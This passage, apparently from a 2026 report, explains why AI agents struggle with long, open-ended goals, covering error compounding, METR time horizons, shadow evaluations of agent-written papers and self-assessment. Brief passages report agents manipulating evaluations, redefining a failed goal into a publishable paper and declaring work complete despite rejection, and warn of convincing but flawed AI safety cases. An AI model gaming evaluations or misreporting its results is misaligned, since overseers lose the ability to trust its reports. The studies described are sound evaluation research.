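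The choice depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Szeider thinks these tendencies probably reflect the models' training data and design, not genuine self-awareness. The set-up may also have encouraged them. The prompt described the model as an autonomous agent that exists in cycles. The model also had no web access or files to work on, so its own situation was one of the few subjects available.

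The projects were more coherent than a series of square-number checkers, so the tasks in Nachkov and colleagues' experiment probably covered a narrow range partly because the model was small. But both experiments used models from 2025, and neither measured whether the goals were worth pursuing. A company that tells an agent to find something useful to do needs to know whether the agent's goals are worthwhile, and how well the agent carries them out doesn't show this.

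## Keeping to a goal over a long task

Even after an agent has found the right goal, reaching it can take hundreds of actions if the goal is open-ended. An agent told to "make this product better" might decide that too many new customers leave. It then needs sub-goals, such as finding the screen where they leave, changing it and measuring the result. The agent breaks each sub-goal down further until it gets to something it can do in one step, such as running a database query.

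An agent can go wrong on a long task in several ways. It may split up the goal badly, for example by planning a redesign without finding out why customers left. It may build on an early mistake, so that one query that counts test accounts as customers leads to a week of work on the wrong screen. It may lose information, such as a manager's warning on the first day not to touch the consent form, because the warning has dropped out of the model's *context*, the text it can see when it picks its next action. It may also drift from the instruction and work on page speed, which is easy to measure but which nobody had complained about.

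### How errors compound

The effect of building on mistakes is the easiest to calculate. If a task has $n$ independent steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result, then the agent succeeds with probability $p^n$. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate $s$:

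$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would look like a tiny improvement on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets an agent complete tasks ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress on short tasks can appear to slow down while the length of tasks models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

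Real agents can also notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of success becomes

$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n.$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, repairing half its errors raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. But if the agent that repairs nine in ten errors also spoils 1% of its correct steps by "fixing" them, its success rate drops to 33%, which is worse than not checking.

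Not every long task is a chain of steps like this. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the same formula to a well-known set of programming puzzles, points out that many of the puzzles depend on one correct mathematical idea rather than a long, error-free derivation. An agent may finish such a puzzle quickly once it has the idea, but will fail without it, however careful it is.

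### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life:

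$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

The model can also be tested against METR's data. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = h\log_2(1/0.8)$, or $0.322h$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would therefore be 80% reliable on tasks of almost nine hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes.

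When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. Later models fit much worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's estimates for that model were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR first estimated about 14.5 hours and one hour, but then found that a setting in its fitting procedure had flattened the curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

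| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (before correction) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a ratio of 0.32 means that agents become 80% reliable at tasks of a given length about six months after they become 50% reliable. With a ratio of 0.10, the delay is about a year.

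### Why the ratio is so low

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the scale and $k$ determines how the failure rate changes with time. The rate is constant when $k$ is 1, falls when $k$ is less than 1 and rises when it is more. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that $k$ was below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, which would make the ratio of horizons about 0.15.

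A low ratio can also arise because tasks differ. Suppose that, at every length, 60% of tasks suit an imaginary agent and 40% don't. Its half-life is 20 hours on the first kind and 30 minutes on the second. Its failure rate is constant within every task, yet its 50% horizon is 5 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon is 28 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The average failure rate appears to fall on longer tasks only because the agent fails nearly all the unsuitable ones, so most of its successes are on tasks that suit it.

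Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve can't distinguish these explanations. If METR's logistic curve gives a ratio of a quarter or less, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates or from a mixture in which the agent becomes more likely to fail as each task goes on. Ord had mentioned the possibility of such mixtures in a footnote to the original paper.

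On many tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, which is direct evidence that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's count, in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence about how agents handle the later stages of a task. It is better evidence that some short tasks are very hard for an agent that can do much longer ones, and retrying the short ones often won't help.

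Repeated attempts can also help to show how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task offer as many chances to fail as one attempt at a two-hour task. The probability that both attempts succeed should then equal the success rate on tasks twice as long. More generally, if $m_2(t)$ is the probability that two attempts at a task of length $t$ both succeed,

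$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed half the time. If that happens with 80-minute tasks instead, the horizon is 1.5 times the task length rather than twice it, and the failure rate rises during the task.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original task collection, the test suggested a rising rate. It suggested the same for nine of the ten strongest models in the larger collection, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. The rate could also rise without the agent getting worse as it works, if difficulty grows faster than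 human time.

Measurement problems also lower the ratio. METR's curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve too shallow. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. A rough adjustment for them gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. METR warns against relying on these numbers, but they suggest that part of the departure from Ord's prediction comes from the measurements.

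Estimates for very high reliability are even less certain. The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Neither curve therefore gives a dependable estimate of how long a task an agent can complete 99 times in 100.

People seem to lose reliability more slowly than agents on long tasks. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks that took about an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success would fall below 1% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the data also mix people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

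### When a model sees its own mistakes

A researcher can find out whether the failure rate changes during a task by varying the length of a single task. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task in which a model had a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and did not have to plan, so any failure came from carrying out the steps.

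All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could also do a single step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

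Both causes contributed. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the rewritten history contained no errors, and it fell further as the researchers added errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes that may be another mistake. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost unaffected by the length of the conversation but still made more errors after seeing errors.

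When Qwen3 models could reason before answering, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. It may also be that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh. The researchers found that these models' reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers.

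Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six. The results with reasoning were much higher:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

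An agent with programming tools would do this sum correctly every time with a short script, so the experiment matters more for steps that a script can't do, such as deciding whether each of 300 customer complaints concerns the same fault. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in simulated household, shopping and web research tasks. But all the models tested date from 2025, and reasoning, the remedy that worked best, is now standard in leading models. So although self-conditioning is a clear example of how a long task can go wrong, it may explain little about why the best agents of late 2026 fail.

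### Training a separate planner

In the running-sum experiment, the model receives a ready-made plan. An agent with a goal usually has to write its own, and many agents plan only one action ahead. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to write an overall plan before the agent starts. The agent, called the executor, receives this plan along with the task.

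The planner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger model first wrote example plans based on successful attempts at the tasks. The researchers tested each plan on two executors, one ordinary and one already trained on such tasks, and discarded it if it made either of them do worse. After fine-tuning the planner on the remaining plans, they trained it further with reinforcement learning. A plan earned a reward if an executor did better with it than without it. This reward was multiplied by $1.2^{\,n-m}$, where $n$ is the number of steps the executor took without the plan and $m$ the number it took with it, so saving three steps raised the reward by 73%.

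The researchers tested the planner on simulated science experiments, household chores and web shopping. The planner helped every executor, and the weakest one gained the most:

| Executor | Average score alone | With the trained planner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 |

GPT-5 also needed fewer steps on the science and household tasks, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4. Some of the benefit comes from planning first. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own plans for the household tasks, its score rose from 75.5 to 79.5, and the much smaller trained planner raised it to 84.0.

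Tasks of about ten steps are short by the standards of late 2026, and each has a score that shows whether a plan helped. A developer training a planner for a goal like "make this product better" would have no such score. A plan written in advance could also do harm on a longer job, where the agent learns things halfway through that should change the plan.

### A simulated business

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, tests whether an agent can make money running a simulated vending machine, with no prescribed steps. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. None of these tasks is hard, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens, far more than the models of the time could hold in context.

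Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in long exchanges unrelated to the business, and they rarely recovered. For instance, an agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived may then misinterpret every consequence of the machine being empty. The researchers found no clear link between these failures and when the context filled up, so limited memory probably wasn't the main cause.

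These models are nearly two years old, so their results are a poor guide to how often current agents would collapse. The test is still useful for separating the parts of the transfer gap. The agent knows its goal, sees the day's sales, and can measure success by counting its money, so when it collapses, it is failing to keep going rather than misunderstanding its goal. The test also shows that a good average profit can hide how bad the worst run is, which an owner needs to know before handing over a real business.

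### Notes, shorter contexts and checkpoints

Developers try to prevent lost context by having agents write notes, or by compaction, which helped to nearly triple one model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Remembering more isn't always better. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that answered without reasoning. Telling a model to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem, and taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. In their running-sum task, a model can safely forget earlier turns because it needs only the latest total. But METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent on such a task needs to know that a fix failed, but it may not need the forty messages it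 spent trying it. A good summary could record the failure without those messages, but a bad one could state a guess as fact and leave the agent with no record that showed the mistake.

*Sub-agents* are another way to keep contexts short. A main agent gives each part of the job to a separate agent, which starts without the others' mistakes in its context and returns only its result. This works best when the parts are independent, as with a thousand one-hour maths problems, which METR doesn't count as a thousand-hour task because a thousand people could do one each. The parts of a product redesign depend on one another, so the main agent has to tell each sub-agent what it needs to know, including the manager's warning about the consent form.

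Training can also help. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* found that models improved more when the attempts they learned from were longer. The attempts averaged about 34 tool calls, a small fraction of the number needed for a job that lasts for weeks.

Finally, an agent can save its work at *checkpoints* and return to the last good one when something goes wrong. If the 100-step task with 99% accuracy per step is divided into ten blocks of ten steps, the agent completes each block correctly 90.4% of the time. If a check catches every faulty block and the agent can redo each one once, its success rate over the whole task rises from 37% to 91%, with about ten extra steps on average. A second attempt at the entire task would raise the rate only to 60%.

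This calculation assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but METR's repeated attempts show that this is often untrue. It also assumes that faulty blocks can be detected. In software, tests can often detect them after every change. An agent that has spent two days working out why customers leave can save its conclusion at a checkpoint, but it has no test to show whether it should return to an earlier one.

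## Judging work that no program can check

An agent without a verifier needs its own standard of quality. It has to decide which idea to try, what evidence would settle the question and when to stop. Suppose an agent investigating why customers left finds that many had slow connections. It could report this as the cause, test whether faster pages keep people from leaving, or drop the idea and look at prices. If the slow connections were a coincidence, a report blaming them could still look as finished as one based on a careful experiment.

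Researchers make such choices constantly and call the skill *research taste*. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Most of the evidence on AI judgement concerns research tasks, because AI companies hope to automate research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research includes many tasks that people can't easily check, so agents might produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, containing serious errors that nobody notices.

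### Two unpublished papers

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the main research question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result like a conference submission. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much noisier. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

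The researchers ran two of these evaluations, each on a different question. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

Both agents ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, additional credit for GPU experiments, and full internet access. A sub-agent that saw only the finished PDF reviewed each draft, and the agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

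The agents managed all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The humans stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The papers' authors nevertheless gave the results low grades:

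| Criterion | Personas | Table data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The problem wasn't the agents' opening ideas, which the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The authors also thought a few minor findings were interesting.

### Five ways the agents failed

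Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. One was misjudging how much evidence a paper needs. The table-data agent tried six statistics of its own design, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internals held no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

The agents were also uncreative when a study ran into trouble. The reviewing sub-agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or weakening their claims, when they needed a better experiment. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and duller each time it discarded one.

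Neither agent backtracked far enough. The table-data agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It could have started again with a sub-agent that had no record of the failed attempts. Instead, it changed the goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to produce a paper and couldn't just report failure.

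Both agents managed their resources badly and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human text how much a person can do in an hour and don't allow for their own speed.

Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it saw good early results from one and stopped exploring after five hours. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

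Drift and wasted budgets are failures to keep to a goal, and they can happen on bounded tasks too. The other three have more to do with judgement. Lack of feedback doesn't explain them, because AI reviewers had already raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. One pointed out, for example, that the personas agent had hand-picked the character traits it studied. But the reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

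This suggests that models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research. If so, developers could use AI reviews as a training reward. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The AI reviews were also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright.

### A second model and the limits of the evidence

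To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent's experiments were also too small, and it again contributed nothing new. It misjudged its budget in the opposite direction, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left for a large test of the best one. But it improved on the earlier runs by finding a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

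Two papers and a rerun are too few to estimate a success rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, since the agents' own reviewers also rejected the drafts. The harness bug may have done some harm, because it forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some context each time.

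The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave a researcher new to the subject the same six days. A good researcher might also have failed to write an acceptable paper in that time. The results therefore don't measure the transfer gap, although they show several ways it could arise.

The models now belong to an older generation. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers using GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but the companies that made these models have since replaced all three with stronger versions.

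### The same model with a score to improve

Opus 4.8 did much better at research in another study from August 2026, where its results could be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Public benchmarks could measure all ten, which included deception, unsupported claims, and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

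Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

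The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes half the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.5, but one that closes 90% on the first, 60% on the second and nothing on the third scores zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers had already decided what counted as success, how to treat one-sided improvements and which side effects were unacceptable. An agent with an open-ended goal would have to make these decisions itself.

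The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same benchmarks. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

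Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who could run the method once might have noticed and fixed the problem.

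In another comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both sets did about equally well. When a score arrives after every half-hour of training, a poor starting idea does little harm, because the agent soon finds out and tries another. The agents that shadowed unpublished papers had no such score, and their early choices mattered much more.

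The two studies also set different requirements. A NeurIPS paper has to contribute something new, whereas an agent reducing sycophancy only has to improve its score. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. The contrast between the studies therefore fits the explanation that the score made the difference, but doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that someone can already measure.

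### Choosing between research proposals

A smaller test of judgement is to ask which of two research proposals is better, as *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with another researcher's preference 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time with preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

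The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Opus 5 (the newest model tested) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at other work. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because the best of 19 models guessing at random on 92 questions would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 may still have some ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and a similar rise occurred when it scored proposals one at a time.

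Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in answer to a question. The models had difficulty partly because, when both proposals answered the same question, they judged them by how well they answered it, which the instructions said not to do. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

The experts could be wrong as well, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before their discussions, the experts spent about six minutes on each proposal. A reader in a thread about *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. Unlike the experts, the models had no discussions. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, with labels based on conference reviewers' scores, but those reviewers often disagree too.

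### Scoring how the agent worked

An evaluator can avoid some of these disagreements by judging how an agent handled evidence instead of what it concluded. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji et al., 2026) does this using only the agent's record, without a reference answer or a final score. A language model reads the record and notes the agent's actions and statements, including its beliefs, predictions and questions. A program discards any note that doesn't quote the record exactly, then links each statement to the actions that tested it. Only the result of an action can support or refute a statement, so an agent gets no credit for thoughtful prose alone.

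Most scores use the same rule:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}.$$

In one run, for example, the agent made 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the status of a claim it had made. It also launched 62 experiments, but read and properly judged the results of only 30. Its score for experiments is the average of 33/59 and 30/62, or 0.52.

Other scores measure whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen, and whether it repairs or explains an idea that the evidence contradicts. The score for honest conduct is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of times the agent manipulated the evaluation, so one manipulation halves the score. Shi and colleagues also describe six habits without ranking them, such as whether an agent refines one idea or tries several.

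They applied the method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, which covered training language models, designing chips and speeding up training. Only 16% to 29% of the agents' claimed improvements were real. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. That fits the shadow evaluations, where both agents soon stopped looking for new approaches.

The method depends on what an agent writes down, so models whose records omit their reasoning score low on experiments. This probably explains why Claude Opus 5 got 0.08 on the language-model tasks while the older GPT-5.5 got 0.51. The method also doesn't measure whether a question was worth asking, so an agent could test a trivial idea with great care and get an excellent score.

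### Is judgement a separate ability?

One explanation for these results is that judgement is a separate ability, which models don't learn from training on checkable tasks because that training never rewards choosing a good question. If so, newer models should keep improving at scored tasks while their judgement stays much the same, and better harnesses shouldn't help their judgement much.

Alternatively, judgement may be improving as other skills are, but from a lower starting point. If so, newer models and longer reasoning should produce better judgement, and a good harness should make up for some of what a model lacks. A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argued that budgeting time, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough depend on the whole system, including the harness, as well as the model.

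*TASTE* fits the view that judgement is separate from general ability, since its scores haven't risen as general ability has. The evidence from harnesses is mixed. Changing both the model and the harness didn't fix most of the failures in the shadow evaluations. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Fable 5 to redesign the harness. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and these didn't fix the main problems. But the pilot runs, which used Opus 4.8 without reasoning, produced much worse papers than the final runs, so more reasoning did help.

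The best evidence that judgement is improving comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which had models propose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. A separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, so a model's programming skill had little effect on its score. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40, its *compute multiplier* is 2.

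GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03 and Opus 4.8's was 0.84. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

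These tasks return a score after each experiment, so Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the metric on four of them. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Without the metric, both models built their own tests, which is close to what an open-ended goal requires. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly.

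Both models lost roughly half their advantage without the metric. If judgement weren't improving, the newer model should have lost a much larger share. At a doubling time of three months, losing half would put models without a metric only about three months behind models with one. However, with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never worked without the metric. The agents also had information that a hidden score existed and that someone had already chosen the problem.

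Even when they had a metric, the models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The models and the experts did not differ in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in the 540 final model submissions they examined, and the experts' submissions had none either.

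Reports on the newest models describe similar weaknesses. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 after expert teams used it on scientific problems. Anthropic found the model very good at literature review and analysis, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to which technical details mattered. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Neither report shows whether these weaknesses are shrinking.

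The conflicting results make more sense if judgement is more than one ability. *TasteVal* measures tactical taste, which training on checkable research tasks can reward because an agent that picks better experiments scores higher. *TASTE* comes closer to measuring strategic taste, which such training doesn't reward, and models show little or no progress on that test. An agent may also struggle to learn when a finished result is too weak if a verifier makes that decision for it. But *TASTE* is a small test based on opinions, so the lack of progress is much less certain than the gains on *TasteVal*.

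If strategic taste lags, it could limit how much agents speed up research. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If agents did half the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at the usual speed, the project would go only about twice as fast.

New shadow evaluations would be a good way to decide between the two explanations. On *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8, which produced the two rejected papers. If judgement improves along with other skills, Opus 5.5 should get clearly better grades on new unpublished questions. If it writes tidier papers that fail for the same reasons, the case for a separate ability will be much stronger.

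## Whether models can predict their own success

An agent with an open-ended goal also needs *self-assessment*, a model's own estimate of whether it will succeed at a task. If finding out why customers left takes interviews that the agent can't conduct, it is better to realise this on the first day than after a week. Most models that researchers have tested are too optimistic, but their estimates do contain some information about whether they will succeed.

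### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two separate aspects of good self-assessment. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates, so that tasks rated at 70% succeed about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

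Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at five. Here are three sets of estimates it might have given beforehand:

| Estimates | Average estimate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every task | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% for the five successes, 90% for the five failures | 92.5% | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 80% for five tasks (four succeed), 20% for the other five (one succeeds) | 50% | 0.8 | 0.16 |

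The first set is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between the tasks. The second ranks the tasks perfectly but greatly overstates the chance of success on those that failed. The third is calibrated and discriminates fairly well. The *Brier score* combines both properties by averaging the squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better.

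Poor calibration is easier to fix from outside than a failure to distinguish between tasks. Someone with a record of past results could learn to read this agent's "90%" as a likely failure, but if the agent gives ten tasks the same estimate, no correction to that estimate can show which ones it is more likely to complete.

### When an attempt is worth making

Suppose success gains $V$, failure loses $L$, and declining the task gains and loses nothing. If the probability of success is $p$, the expected value of an attempt is

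$$pV - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{V+L}.$$

If $V$ and $L$ are both 1, the agent should attempt the task when its chance of success is above one half. An agent that estimates its chance at 0.8 expects to gain 0.6, so it attempts the task. If its true chance is 0.4, it should have declined, because the expected result is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$.

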